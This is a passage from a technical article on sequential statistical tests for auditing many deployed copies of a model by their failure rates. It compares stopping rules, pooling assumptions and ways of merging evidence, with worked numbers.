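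Stopping all the copies together takes many more sessions. In the running example, a sound fleet would need about 2,100 sessions per copy, or 42,000 in total, compared with 22,600 in total when each copy stops separately. All 20 copies keep running until the slowest one finishes, and a copy that has already crossed the clearance boundary can also fail again and move back inside. A single copy in the middle of the indifference zone, with a failure rate near 0.39%, would take about 3,000 sessions to judge on its own and would delay the verdicts on all the others.

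Bartroff and Song compared the methods on 20 independent streams, ten of them signals, with limits of 5% on false alarms and 20% on misses. These are the average totals over all streams:

| Procedure | Observations in total |
|---|---|
| Sequential Holm | 1,273 |
| Separate tests with Bonferroni boundaries | 1,337 |
| Holm's test with a fixed sample size | 3,040 |
| Intersection rule | 3,406 |

Here the intersection rule needed more data than a non-sequential test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule, because its actual error rates were 0.4% for false alarms and 1.3% for misses, far below the limits, so it could have used narrower boundaries. When Song and Fellouris instead set the boundaries by simulation, so that each procedure made exactly as many errors as permitted, the intersection rule finished sooner, on average, than the last of the separate tests. The rule keeps observing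 streams that have already crossed a boundary, and this extra evidence allows narrower boundaries.

The better approach therefore depends on whether the auditor needs to save money or time. If every session costs money to run and score, the copies should leave the audit one by one. If the copies run in parallel at little cost and the auditor needs all the verdicts as early as possible, stopping every test together can be quicker.

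### The least that any procedure needs

Song and Fellouris show how much better another rule could do when the streams are independent and stop together. Their lower bound applies to every procedure that meets the two familywise limits.

Suppose that either all 20 copies are good, or copy 7 is bad and the other 19 are good. Only copy 7's sessions help distinguish these cases, because the other copies behave identically in both. Deciding about copy 7 is therefore the single-copy problem of the previous section, with a limit of 1% on each kind of error. A good copy supplies evidence at a rate of I0 = 0.0067 per session, so by Wald's lower bound the audit must last at least 670 sessions per copy.

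For a bad copy the argument runs the other way. The rival possibility is that the copy is good, and its sessions supply evidence at the rate I1 = 0.0141. When the fleet contains both kinds of copy and the limits α and β are small, the expected number of sessions per copy is at least approximately the larger of

|log β| / I0  and  |log α| / I1.

The formula pairs the limit on misses with the good copies because clearing a copy means ruling out that it is bad. In the running example, the value is 683 for the good copies and 327 for the bad ones, so the good copies determine the length of the audit. If the copies had different information rates, the formula would use the lowest rate among the good copies and the lowest among the bad ones. The hardest stream sets the bound because the auditor has to exclude every rival possibility, and the last one excluded differs from the truth in a single,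 uninformative copy. Rivals that differ in several copies are easier to exclude because all of those copies supply evidence against them.

The number of copies doesn't appear in this bound, but the intersection rule still approaches the bound as the error limits tend to zero. The rule's clearance boundary is |log β| + log 20, and log 20 stays at 3.0 while |log β| grows indefinitely. The extra wait for the slowest copy also grows, but only like the square root of the boundary. Both additions therefore become negligible relative to the total, and the ratio of the rule's expected sample size to the smallest possible one tends to 1.

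Statisticians call this first-order asymptotic optimality. Song and Fellouris point out that it also means no other way of dividing the error allowance among the streams can bring a first-order improvement for audits that stop all streams together. *Sequential Multiple Testing with Generalized Error Control* (Song and Fellouris, 2016) extends the result to streams whose observations depend on earlier ones, provided that the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough.

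### When the auditor knows how many copies are bad

The lower bound came from the need to rule out a set of bad copies that differs from the true set by one copy. Outside information can exclude such sets and so shorten the audit. For example, a deployment record might show that a faulty prompt went to exactly five copies without showing which five. A sixth copy then cannot be bad, and the closest remaining alternatives swap a bad copy for a good one. Two copies therefore provide evidence against each alternative, at a combined rate of I0 + I1 = 0.0208. This lowers the first-order bound from 683 sessions per copy to 221. The saving is larger than the halving in Song and Fellouris's symmetric simulation because bad copies here provide evidence twice as fast as good ones.

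Under their *gap rule*, the auditor ranks the copies by score, stops when the fifth highest score exceeds the sixth by at least c, and flags the top five. No score has to reach a fixed level. A sufficient value of c is |log 0.01| + log(5 × 15) = 8.9, where 5 × 15 = 75 is the number of possible swaps between a bad copy and a good one. False alarms and misses always occur together, since flagging a good copy means leaving out a bad one.

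The formula for c is very conservative. With ten streams, five of them signals, and a gap of 10, it guarantees an error rate of no more than about 0.11%, but the simulated rate was 0.006%. Song and Fellouris therefore recommend finding the thresholds by simulation before the audit begins. Ordinary simulation would rarely produce such an error, so they simulate fleets in which one good and one bad copy have swapped places. This makes the "wrong" verdict the usual one, and they correct for the swap by weighting each run with a likelihood ratio.

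The gap rule is reliable only if the count it uses is correct. It cannot return fewer than five copies. If the deployment record is out of date and all 20 copies are fine, random variation will eventually open a large enough gap between the fifth and sixth scores, and the auditor will flag five good copies.

Often an auditor can at best bound the number of affected copies, and the *gap-intersection rule* covers this case. Suppose that at most five copies received the new prompt. The audit ends in the ordinary way if every score is outside the boundaries and no more than five are positive. It can also end early if five copies have passed the alarm boundary and the fifth-highest score is far enough above the sixth. The auditor then doesn't need to clear the other 15 individually, because at most five copies can have the new prompt and five are already flagged.

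If exactly five copies are bad, this lowers the first-order bound from 683 sessions to 327. If only four are bad, the auditor still must clear every other copy, and the first-order bound stays at 683. In Song and Fellouris's simulation with ten streams and between three and seven signals, the rule needed about 142 observations per stream when the number of signals was at either limit and 153 when it was in the middle.

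Xing (2026), in *Sequential multiple testing with multiple hypotheses and prior information*, generalises these rules to any prior information that can be written as a list of allowed configurations, each of which assigns a true hypothesis to every stream. The paper also allows more than two hypotheses per stream, so an auditor could add a "borderline" category between acceptable and unacceptable.

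At each step, the auditor finds the verdict that best fits each copy's record. If the resulting configuration is on the list, the auditor compares its likelihood with those of its rivals and stops once the configuration's lead over every rival is large enough. Without prior information, there would be over a million rivals to check. Xing proves that the auditor need only check those that differ from the leading configuration by a minimal set of changes, which here leaves 20 comparisons. When the auditor knows the exact number of bad copies, the procedure reduces to the gap rule. With three categories of known size, the auditor must also check rotations, in which three copies, one from each category, exchange categories in a cycle.

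A suitable prior for a fleet is that copies on the same server received the same prompt. Suppose there are four servers with five copies each, and each server's copies are either all good or all bad. Any two possible sets of bad copies then differ by at least five copies. If every copy is good, evidence against the alternative that one server's copies are bad accumulates at 5 × I0, so the first-order bound is about 137 sessions per copy.

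Xing's procedure reaches this bound only for extremely strict limits. It can't stop until the best-fitting verdicts on individual copies agree with the list. After one early failure, "bad" is the best-fitting verdict on a copy until about 254 clean sessions offset it. A sound fleet of 20 has about a 94% chance of at least one failure in 137 sessions, so the audit would usually run much longer than the bound suggests. With failures this rare, it would be better to add up the scores of the five copies on each server before comparing anything.

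### What first-order optimality hides

For a sound fleet of 20 copies, the first-order formula gives 683 sessions per copy, but the intersection rule with guaranteed boundaries takes about 2,100. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as the error limits shrink, but the difference can still grow, as it does between n and n + √n as n increases.

In *Sequential Multiple Testing*, Liu and Song (2026) simulate 20 identical streams with no signals, which is the structure of a sound fleet. As they reduce the error limit, the difference between the rule's expected sample size and the first-order approximation keeps growing. They prove that the difference between the rule's expected sample size and the true minimum stays bounded, a stronger property called second-order asymptotic optimality. The growing difference in the simulation therefore comes from a poor approximation rather than an inefficient rule.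 The proof covers the gap rule, and also the intersection rule with familywise limits if α and β shrink at the same rate.

They also derive a better approximation to the minimum. When several rivals tie for the hardest to exclude, as they do with identical copies, the minimum is approximately

|log α| / I + h √|log α| / I^(3/2),

where I is the rate at which evidence accumulates against the hardest rivals. The new term measures the wait for the slowest copy. Over n sessions, random variation moves each score away from its average path by an amount proportional to √n, and the audit can't end until the unluckiest copy has caught up. The constant h is the average of the largest of several normally distributed variables, one for each tied rival, with the same variances and correlations as the evidence from one session. If only one rival is hardest to exclude, h is zero and the first-order formula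 is already accurate to within a bounded error.

For the running example, I is 0.0067. The evidence from one session has a standard deviation of 0.073, and the largest of 20 independent standard normal variables averages 1.87, so h is about 0.136. The correction adds about 530 sessions to the first-order term of 683, which gives an estimate of about 1,210. With limits of one in a hundred million instead of 1%, the first-order term would be about 2,730 and the correction about 1,060. The correction would be twice as large, but it would be 39% of the first-order term instead of 78%.

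Even the corrected figure is well short of 2,100. Some of the remaining gap comes from the log 20 in the boundary, which alone accounts for about 445 sessions at the rate I0. In the theory, any fixed number of sessions is negligible because it doesn't grow as the limits shrink, but an auditor still has to pay for them. Liu and Song's proof bounds the excess for the rule in their simulation, but the bound grows with the square of the number of possible configurations and exceeds 40 trillion observations for 20 streams. The excess in their simulations is evidently far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show how small. These formulas are useful for comparing designs, but the number of sessions to budget for an audit with 1% limits should come from simulation.

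### When some wrong verdicts are acceptable

Familywise limits can become prohibitive when the number of hypotheses is large, as Song and Fellouris note in their paper on generalized error control. An auditor can relax them by tolerating a fixed number of mistakes, for example by accepting one wrong verdict of either kind and limiting the chance of two or more to 1%. Song and Fellouris's sum-intersection rule adds the two smallest absolute scores and stops when the sum reaches |log 0.01| + log 190 = 9.9, where 190 is the number of pairs among 20 copies. Only rivals that differ from the truth in at least two copies now matter, so the first-order bound for a sound fleet halves from 683 sessions to 342.

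The false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged copies, is the better target when the auditor expects many flags and each one starts a follow-up that takes little effort and can be reversed. If an audit of 20,000 copies selects 1,000 for closer inspection, ten sound copies among them waste only a little effort, so the auditor has no reason to insist on none. The advantage depends on how many copies are bad. In a sound fleet every flag is false, so the share of false alarms is 100% whenever anything is flagged, and the false discovery rate equals the familywise rate. The advantage is also small in a small fleet under strict limits, because a procedure that keeps the false discovery rate below 1% for 20 copies also keeps the familywise rate below 20%. Liu and Song use this relationship to show that the intersection rule, with unchanged boundaries, is second-order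 optimal for limits on false discoveries and on missed signals among the cleared copies. *Asymptotically optimal sequential FDR and pFDR control with (or without) prior information* (2019) similarly shows that the gap rule remains first-order optimal for error measures that stay within constant multiples of the familywise rates.

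## How much sooner can the audit stop if the copies share one parameter?

With separate tests, clearing a sound fleet of 20 takes about 22,600 sessions, because every copy needs its own verdict. Under arrangement (a), where all copies have the same failure rate, one verdict covers the whole fleet. The auditor can pool all the sessions into one stream and run Wald's test as if a single copy had produced them. A sound fleet then passes after about 670 sessions on average, or 33 per copy. A fleet at the unacceptable rate sets off the alarm after about 390, or 20 per copy.

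The audit can stop sooner because evidence from independent streams adds up. Fellouris and Tartakovsky (2013), in *Unstructured sequential testing in sensor networks*, show that when every affected stream is known in advance, the streams' log likelihood ratios add up to a single score, and their information rates also add. If each round of the audit takes one session from each of the 20 copies, a sound fleet supplies 20 × 0.0067 = 0.135 of evidence per round, so reaching the 4.50 needed to clear it takes about 33 rounds. If the copies run at the same time, the audit lasts about as long as 33 consecutive sessions on one copy. It can't clear the fleet in fewer than 26 rounds, since it needs at least 508 clean sessions.

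The number of sessions the pooled test needs doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. With 20,000 copies, it still passes a sound fleet after about 670 sessions, so the auditor leaves more than 19,000 copies unexamined. Testing each copy separately would take 43 million sessions in total.

If the copies share no parameter, scheduling can't produce a saving like this. Tsopelakos, Fellouris and Milenkovic (2026), in *Sequential anomaly identification with sampling constraints for composite hypotheses*, study audits in which each source has its own unknown distribution and the auditor can observe only some sources at a time. With equal limits on false alarms and misses, the best policy divides the observations so that evidence about every source accumulates at the same rate. In a sound fleet of identical copies, each copy therefore gets equal turns. The first-order formula then gives 20 × 683,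 or about 13,700 sessions, compared with 683 for the pooled test.

### When a few copies are different

Suppose the auditor pools the sessions, but some copies fail at 1% and the rest at 0.1%. If the auditor picks a copy at random for each session, the pooled stream behaves exactly like one copy with the fleet's average failure rate. With six bad copies out of 20, that average is 0.37%, just below the break-even rate of about 0.39%, where the score has no drift. The pooled score therefore drifts downwards, towards clearing the fleet despite its six bad copies. With a seventh bad copy, the score would drift upwards.

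The calculation that gave the exact error rates for a single copy also gives the chance that the pooled test clears each of these fleets.

| Copies at 1%, out of 20 | Average failure rate | Chance that the pooled test clears the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 0.145% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.235% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.325% | 72% |
| 6 | 0.37% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.415% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.55% | 20% |

Even when half the copies are bad, the pooled test passes the fleet one time in five. Separate tests with Bonferroni boundaries would have at most a 1% chance of missing any bad copy. Averaging can also hide a single very bad copy. If 19 copies fail 0.1% of the time and one fails 5% of the time, the average failure rate is 0.345%, and the pooled test passes the fleet about two times in three.

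A test's operating characteristic is the chance of a pass as a function of the true rate. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test for the detection of a single electron spin* uses it to judge how the test performs when the true rate matches neither hypothesis. A mixed fleet is such a case, and it also takes longer to audit. With six bad copies, the audit takes about 1,200 sessions on average, nearly twice as many as for a sound fleet.

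Choosing a different pair of rates changes the break-even rate, but not enough to solve the problem. University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* tabulates the break-even rate for many pairs, with limits of 5% on false alarms and 10% on misses. For a tolerable rate of 0.5% and an unacceptable rate of 1%, it is 0.722%, so about 44% of the copies would need to have the higher rate for the pooled score to tend upwards. With an unacceptable rate of 10%, the share needed is still about 29%.

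The auditor could instead design the pooled test to detect a single bad copy, by testing an average failure rate of 0.1% against one of 0.145%. These rates are so close that clearing a sound fleet would take about 57,000 sessions, two and a half times as many as with separate tests. An alarm also wouldn't identify the bad copy, because the likelihood ratio for yes/no data depends only on the total numbers of failures and trials (Lauritzen, 2004, *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*). Five failures from one copy therefore count the same as one failure from each of five copies.

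That throws away useful information. In the fleet with six bad copies, an average audit produces between four and five failures, about four fifths of them from the bad copies. The auditor could use this pattern to test whether the copies are really alike, which a later section covers.

### Two shared rates and an unknown split

Arrangement (b) allows a mixed fleet, in which the bad copies share one unknown failure rate and the good copies share another.

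In *Searching for Anomalies over Composite Hypotheses*, Hemo, Gafni and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt at a problem of this kind, finding one abnormal process among several when the normal processes share an unknown value and the observer can watch only some of them at a time. Their algorithm estimates the normal value by combining data from every process that currently looks normal. It also revisits all the processes from time to time, so that this estimate keeps improving while the search concentrates on a process that looks abnormal.

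In a simulation with five processes, two of them watched at a time, the algorithm did nearly as well as a version that knew both values. Hemo and colleagues could prove only a much weaker result, that the chance of error falls polynomially as the stopping threshold (a log likelihood ratio) rises. If the error were inversely proportional to the square of the threshold, for example, doubling the threshold would only divide the error by four. In Wald's test, doubling it from 4.6 to 9.2 reduces the error limit from 1% to 0.01%.

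Xing and colleagues close this gap for audits that observe every stream in every round. They assume that all the bad copies share one failure rate in the unacceptable range, and that all the others share one rate in the tolerable range. The possible combinations of bad copies and rates form what they call the structured parameter space. It excludes, for example, a fleet in which one bad copy fails at 2% and another at 5%.

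After each round, the auditor reaches a provisional verdict by checking whether each copy's record fits better with some unacceptable rate or some tolerable one. The auditor then computes three numbers.

- The *adaptive joint likelihood*, written L̂, measures how well the auditor has been predicting the fleet. Before each round, the auditor estimates each copy's rate from its earlier sessions. L̂ is multiplied by the probability that these estimates gave to the new results.
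- L_false is the highest likelihood of the whole record under any listed state in which at least one of the flagged copies is actually good.
- L_miss is the highest likelihood under any listed state in which at least one of the unflagged copies is actually bad.

The audit stops at the first round when both

L̂ / L_false ≥ 1/α  and  L̂ / L_miss ≥ 1/β,

and the provisional verdict becomes final. With limits of 1%, the auditor stops once the predictions have done at least 100 times better than every listed state that would make the verdict wrong.

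Xing and colleagues compare this test with a version of the intersection rule for unknown rates. That version has the same formulas and thresholds but differs in the states in L_false and L_miss, because it lets each copy in a rival state have any rate. It has more rivals to exclude, so it can never stop sooner than this test on the same record.

### Why false alarms stay rare

Suppose the test flags a copy that is actually good. Then L_false covers the true state of the fleet, so it is at least as large as the likelihood of the record under that state. When the audit stopped, L̂ was at least 100 times L_false, so it was also at least 100 times that likelihood.

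The auditor chooses every estimate before seeing the results it predicts, so the ratio of L̂ to the true likelihood is a fair bet against the truth, as in the plug-in method for a single copy. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%, and the same argument with L_miss limits the chance of any miss.

This proof uses a single bet for the whole fleet instead of adding up error probabilities over copies as Bonferroni does. The thresholds are therefore 100 whether the fleet has 20 copies or 20,000.

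A large fleet still makes the test slower, because L̂ depends on a separate estimate for each copy. Hemo and colleagues note that poor early estimates permanently lower an adaptive likelihood of this kind, even after the auditor has collected plenty of data. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1, predicting the next observation from the average of the previous t lowers the log likelihood by about 1/(2t). Over 70 rounds this adds up to about 2.4 per copy. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of copies, so for ten copies it is about 24, compared with a threshold of 4.6.

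Ville's inequality would still apply if the auditor predicted each session from one shared estimate for all the copies that looked good so far and another for all those that looked bad. The auditor would then have two rates to learn instead of 20.

### The rival that takes longest to exclude

As with separate verdicts, the rival that is hardest to exclude sets the length of the audit. For each possible mistake, Xing and colleagues find the listed state that is hardest to tell from the truth. Let I_miss be the average evidence per round against the hardest state with an additional bad copy, and I_false the average evidence against the hardest state in which one of the bad copies is good. Every test that meets the error limits needs at least approximately

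the larger of |log β| / I_miss and |log α| / I_false

rounds on average. They also prove a version that holds for limits of ordinary size. With both limits at 1%, it replaces |log 0.01| = 4.61 by 4.42, so little is lost.

Their test achieves this bound to first order. The proof requires the average evidence per round to settle near its expected value quickly enough. For yes/no data, the auditor can ensure this by excluding failure rates very close to 0 or 1.

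Two misprints make this part of the paper hard to use. The condition that the average evidence converges should concern the probability that this average falls short of its expected value by at least ε, so the inequality should end in −ε. With the printed +ε, the probability tends to 1 instead of 0, and no model could satisfy the condition. The corollary on optimality also gives the thresholds a and b as approximately |log α| and |log β|, but these should be the values of log a and log b. An auditor who followed the printed version with a 1% limit on false alarms would set a to 4.6 instead of 100, which only guarantees that the chance of a false alarm is below 22%.

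The paper's worked example has ten streams of normally distributed data with variance 1. A stream is a signal if its mean is at least 0.1 and noise if its mean is at most −0.1. Five streams are signals with mean 0.5, and five are noise with mean −0.5. For data like this, the evidence per observation against a wrong mean is half the squared distance between the wrong mean and the true one.

Without shared values, the rival hypothesis that is hardest to rule out has a mean of −0.1 for one signal, just inside the noise range, and the true means for all the other streams. The evidence against this rival is 0.6²/2 = 0.18 per round.

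With shared values, that rival isn't on the list, because the other noise streams have a mean of −0.5 and all noise must have the same mean. If one signal is relabelled as noise, the five real noise streams have to move with it to a common mean. The best compromise is −1/3, which is 5/6 away from the relabelled signal and 1/6 away from each of the others. The evidence per round is

(5/6)²/2 + 5 × (1/6)²/2 = 5/12, or about 0.417.

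The problem is symmetric, so relabelling a noise stream as a signal gives the same figure. With 1% error limits, the first-order formula gives 11 rounds if the copies share one parameter and 26 if they don't.

With the guaranteed thresholds, the test would take about 70 rounds rather than 11, because it also has to make up for about 24 units lost to poor early predictions. The paper's simulations look better than this because they compare the shared-value test with the intersection rule at the same *actual* error rates, which are far below the guaranteed limits. In that comparison, the shared-value test needed fewer observations at every error level, and the first-order formula fitted well. To get most of this benefit, an auditor would have to find lower thresholds by simulation, as with the gap rule.

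### When the good copies sit on the limit

Suppose that in the running example five of the 20 copies fail in exactly 1% of sessions and the other 15 in exactly 0.1%. By the same formula, knowing that the rates are shared then saves nothing to first order. The mislabeling of a bad copy that is hardest to rule out gives it a rate of 0.1%, the highest tolerable rate. The good copies already have that rate, so their rates don't have to change and they supply no additional evidence. The information rates therefore stay at 0.0141 and 0.0067 per round, their values without shared rates.

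Sharing rates across copies saves sessions when the copies' failure rates are well inside their ranges. Suppose the five bad copies fail in 5% of sessions and the 15 good ones in 0.02%. Without shared rates, the auditor has to rule out that any of the good copies fails at 1%, which takes about 510 sessions per copy to first order. With shared rates, any other bad copy would fail about as often as the five obviously bad ones, so the auditor only has to rule out a rate of about 5%, which takes about 100 sessions per copy.

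Knowing the failure rate of sound copies beforehand helps an auditor flag bad ones. Hemo and colleagues prove that if the normal value is known, evidence against an abnormal process accumulates at a rate set by how far its true value is from the normal one. If the normal value isn't known, the rate depends instead on how far the true value is from the nearest value in the normal range. If a long and trusted record shows that sound copies fail in 0.02% of sessions, evidence against a copy that fails in 1% of sessions accumulates at 0.029 per session, twice the rate in the running example. But this only works if the sound copies in the present fleet still fail at the old rate.

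### If the shared rates are not quite shared

Xing and colleagues test what happens when the assumption is slightly wrong. They use the same ten streams but vary the mean of one signal between 0.1 and 1, while the other four stay at 0.5. The threshold for both log likelihood ratios is 20.

The intersection rule takes longest when the odd signal is weak, because it waits for the hardest stream. It speeds up until the odd signal reaches 0.5 and then stays about the same, because the other streams determine the length. The shared-value test gets faster over the whole range and always stops sooner than the intersection rule. The paper concludes that the shared-value test is satisfactorily robust.

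The experiment's results cover only how long the tests took, not how often they were wrong, so they don't justify that conclusion. Stopping early is no advantage if the verdict is less reliable. The argument from Ville's inequality also no longer applies. It requires the true state to be on the list, so that L_false or L_miss is at least as large as that state's likelihood. If the signals have different means, the true state isn't on the list, and nothing guarantees the error limits.

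Suppose the fleet with bad copies at 5% also has a sixth bad copy that fails at only 1%, perhaps because its users rarely ask for the task that causes the trouble. If the thresholds are set so that the test clears good copies after about 100 sessions each, this copy has a 37% chance of having no failures by then. Its record will look much more like those of the good copies than those of the copies at 5%, so the test will clear it, even though the nominal limit on such misses was 1%. The intersection rule would have continued testing, because it has to rule out a 1% failure rate for every copy it clears.

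### What if every copy is bad?

In the Gaussian example, the shared-value test does not have a higher information rate even when all ten streams are alike, each a signal with a mean of 0.5. The paper's formula gives a rate of 0.18, the same as without shared values.

This happens because the list still includes states with nine signals and one noise stream. When all ten streams are actually signals, the other nine don't constrain the mean of the stream labeled as noise, so a rival state can have that mean at −0.1. Only that stream's own observations provide evidence against the rival. For the same reason, the rate is 0.18 when all ten streams are noise, which corresponds to the sound fleet that most auditors hope to find.

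If the auditor assumes instead that all ten streams have one common mean, the only states to rule out are those in which all ten are noise. Every stream provides evidence against those states, so the evidence accumulates at 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 per round. This table compares the three assumptions, using the lower of the two rates (I_false and I_miss) where both exist.

| Signals out of ten | Each stream has its own mean | Signals share one mean, noise another | All ten share one mean |
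|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.18 | 0.26 | assumption false |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 | 0.33 | assumption false |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.42 | assumption false |

The rate increases by a factor of ten if all ten copies share one value, but by a factor of 2.3 at most if they share two values between unknown groups. The large saving comes entirely from assuming that no copy can differ from the others, since the shared-value test is already optimal to first order under the weaker assumption of two values.

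Fellouris and Tartakovsky prove a similar limit for an auditor who only wants to know whether any copy is bad, not which ones. If any subset of the copies could be bad, clearing a fleet of identical copies takes at least as many rounds, to first order, as clearing a single copy. In the running example, that limit is 683 rounds, while the same formula gives 34 for the pooled test.

Assumptions between these two extremes give intermediate savings, as in the earlier example of servers whose copies are either all good or all bad. If the ten streams can only change in two blocks of five, the rate for a fleet of ten signals is 0.9, and with blocks of two it is 0.36. If an auditor can show from deployment records that prompts reach whole servers at a time, they can justify part of the saving without claiming that the entire fleet is uniform.

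All these results describe a fleet of fixed size as the error limits shrink. Song and Fellouris note that the number of streams can be very large in practice and suggest studying the case where it grows as the error limits tend to zero. That theory would be more relevant to a fleet of thousands of copies, each with a short record.

The session records are little help in checking whether the copies share one parameter, the assumption that produces the saving. When the pooled test clears the running example's fleet, each copy has typically contributed only 33 or 34 sessions. A copy that fails in 1% of its sessions has about a 71% chance of completing 34 without a failure.

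## Can the auditor tell that something in the fleet is wrong before knowing which copies?

An auditor who can't show that the copies share a failure rate can still combine their records to support the weaker claim that at least one copy is bad. That may be enough to justify pausing a rollout or examining every copy more closely. Small signs of trouble in many copies can add up to strong evidence before any single copy's record is convincing.

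The tests in this section can reject the *global null*, the hypothesis that every copy in the fleet has a tolerable failure rate. They can raise an alarm but can't clear the fleet. As the previous section explained, merging the records doesn't make clearing it any faster.

### Merging the evidence

Each copy has its own e-process, which in the running example is the likelihood ratio of a 1% failure rate to a 0.1% rate. The auditor combines these e-processes into one measure of evidence and sets the alarm threshold so that the chance of a false fleet-wide alarm is at most 1%.

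In an example with three copies, the first has two failures and 101 clean sessions, for a likelihood ratio of 40. The second has two failures and 178 clean sessions, for a ratio of 20. The third has no failures and 254 clean sessions, for a ratio of 0.1. Bharti and colleagues compare four ways to merge such ratios.

- *Maximum with Bonferroni:* the largest ratio must reach 3 × 100 = 300. Here it is 40.
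- *Average:* the mean of the ratios must reach 100. Here it is 20.
- *Product:* the ratios multiplied together must reach 100. Here they give 80.
- *Balanced mixture:* the mean of the average and the product must reach 100. Here it is 50.

None of them raises an alarm on this record, though the product comes close.

The average is the amount a gambler ends up with after splitting £1 equally among bets on the copies. The product is the amount the gambler ends up with by betting the whole £1 on the first copy, then everything from that bet on the second, and so on. This second strategy is fair if the copies' records are independent, a condition the average doesn't need, as a later section explains.

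The average never raises the alarm later than the maximum. If one ratio in a fleet of 20 reaches 2,000, the average is at least 2,000/20 = 100, whatever the other copies contribute. The product of the likelihood ratios equals the likelihood ratio of all the sessions taken together, so it is the pooled test from the previous section, and good copies lower it in the same way.

The quickest merge for 20 copies depends on how many are bad. If every copy fails in 1% of its sessions, the product raises the alarm after about 20 rounds of one session per copy, while the maximum needs about 120 rounds to have a 50% chance of raising it. If only one copy is bad, the maximum takes about 600 rounds and the average takes no longer than that, but the product has only about a 2% chance of ever raising the alarm.

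The balanced mixture splits its stake in half, so its log is at most 0.69 below the log of the better of the two. Making up that difference takes two or three rounds if every copy is bad and about 50 if only one is.

The auditor can concentrate on the copies that look worst instead of sampling every copy equally. In *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) study tests that take one observation at a time from whichever stream the tester chooses, based on the results so far. They prove that choosing this way doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm. Under the global null, where nothing is wrong with any copy, no copy offers a favourable bet, so the tester can't gain an advantage by choosing among them.

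Adding up evidence also works for an auditor watching for a change in behaviour. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes a rule that sums a change statistic over all streams. The rule raises an alarm whenever the matching Bonferroni rule would, and sometimes before any single stream has crossed its own threshold. However, it doesn't identify which streams changed.

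### The price of learning each bet

Bharti and colleagues prove upper bounds on the expected time to an alarm when the auditor doesn't know what deviation to expect and adapts the bets on each stream as data arrive. This table gives the terms they identify as dominant when the number of streams k is large and the error limit α is small. It omits constant factors and the size of the deviation.

| Merge | One bad stream | All k streams bad |
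|---|---|---|
| Maximum with Bonferroni | log(1/α) + log k | log(1/α) + log k |
| Average | log(1/α) + log k | log(1/α) |
| Product | log(1/α) + k log k | (1/k) log(1/α) |
| Balanced mixture | log(1/α) + log k | (1/k) log(1/α) |

The last column suggests that the product would detect trouble in 250 bad streams 250 times as fast as in one. Their full bound doesn't support that. If every stream deviates from the intended behaviour by ε on average, the bound for the product is, up to constants,

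log(1/α)/(kε²) + log(1/ε²)/ε² + log(1/(kε⁴))/(kε⁴).

The middle term doesn't depend on k, the number of bad streams. It comes from learning each stream's bet separately. A stream's bets lose money until they have the right direction and size, and the proof allows for a loss of up to 2 log(4t) in log wealth after t rounds. Multiplying the wealth of k streams adds up their losses in log wealth as well as their gains, so extra streams don't make the gains overtake the losses any sooner. With ε = 0.1 and 250 streams, the first term would be larger than the middle one only if α were below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

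An auditor who names the unacceptable rate in advance avoids this problem. The likelihood ratios in the running example use a fixed bet, so the product's delay shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of bad copies. But a fixed bet keeps losing on good copies, at 0.0067 per session in the example. Adaptive bets on a good copy shrink towards zero, so their losses grow only logarithmically, which is why the product has a finite bound even with one bad copy.

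Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams with an error limit of 1% and ran each setting 1,000 times. The bad streams had a mean of 0.1 instead of zero. When only a few streams were bad (the paper gives the share as 5% in one place and 1% in another), the product hadn't raised an alarm after 1,000 rounds. The other three merges behaved almost identically and raised one much sooner. With 30% of the streams bad, all four typically took between 140 and 200 rounds. With 75% bad, the product and the balanced mixture took at most about 50 rounds, and the other two took longer. In both the 30% and 75% settings, the product first fell towards zero and then climbed steeply, as one would expect if the bets lose money at the start.

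They also audited ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images without training on the specific task. The ten streams were groups of images such as brain scans and mammograms, and the deviation was the model's prediction minus the true label. The average error was at least 0.05 in eight of the ten groups, and the product and the balanced mixture raised the alarm first. The researchers then corrected the predictions for every group except colon endoscopy, which left one stream with an average error of about −0.09. This time the maximum and the average raised the alarm first, and the balanced mixture did so soon after.

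The original predictions had errors of different signs, such as +0.31 for brain CT scans and −0.30 for CT scans of Covid patients. These errors average 0.005 over the ten groups, so an auditor who pooled equal numbers of images from each group and tested the overall mean would have found almost nothing wrong. The merges avoid this problem because the bets on each group can go in either direction, so errors of both signs count as evidence.

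### Betting on every possible set of bad copies

The balanced mixture is designed for fleets in which either one copy is bad or all of them are. If five of the 20 copies are bad, the product shrinks, because the 15 good copies subtract more evidence than the five bad ones add. The average keeps growing, but in the long run only as fast as the evidence from a single bad copy.

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, fill this gap by splitting the stake among all possible sets of bad copies. With three copies there are seven such sets. For each set, the auditor multiplies the likelihood ratios of its members. With the ratios from before (40, 20 and 0.1), this gives:

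- single copies: 40, 20 and 0.1, with a mean of 20
- pairs: 800, 4 and 2, with a mean of 269
- all three copies: 80

The auditor then takes a weighted average of 20, 269 and 80, with weights fixed in advance. Equal weights give 123, which is enough for an alarm, although none of the four earlier merges reached its threshold. Most of the evidence comes from the bet on the pair of suspicious copies.

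For K copies, the merged evidence is

E = β₁ × (mean over single copies) + β₂ × (mean over pairs) + ... + β_K × (product of all K),

where the weights β add up to 1. The average, the product and the balanced mixture are all special cases. Dubey and Huo prove that the expected log evidence is highest if β_l equals the auditor's prior probability that exactly l copies are bad. For an auditor who has no such prior and wants the best result in the worst case, the plain average is optimal.

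Let D be the information rate of a bad copy, which is 0.0141 per session in the running example. If l copies are bad and every β is above zero, the log of E eventually grows by l × D per round. This is because one set in the mixture contains exactly the bad copies. Its product grows at that rate, since no good copies slow it down, and E always includes a fixed share of it. With five bad copies out of 20, the rate is 0.070 per round, compared with 0.014 for the average and −0.031 for the product over all 20 copies. Dubey and Huo also prove that no valid procedure can have a delay shorter than |log α|/(l × D), to first order as α tends to zero.

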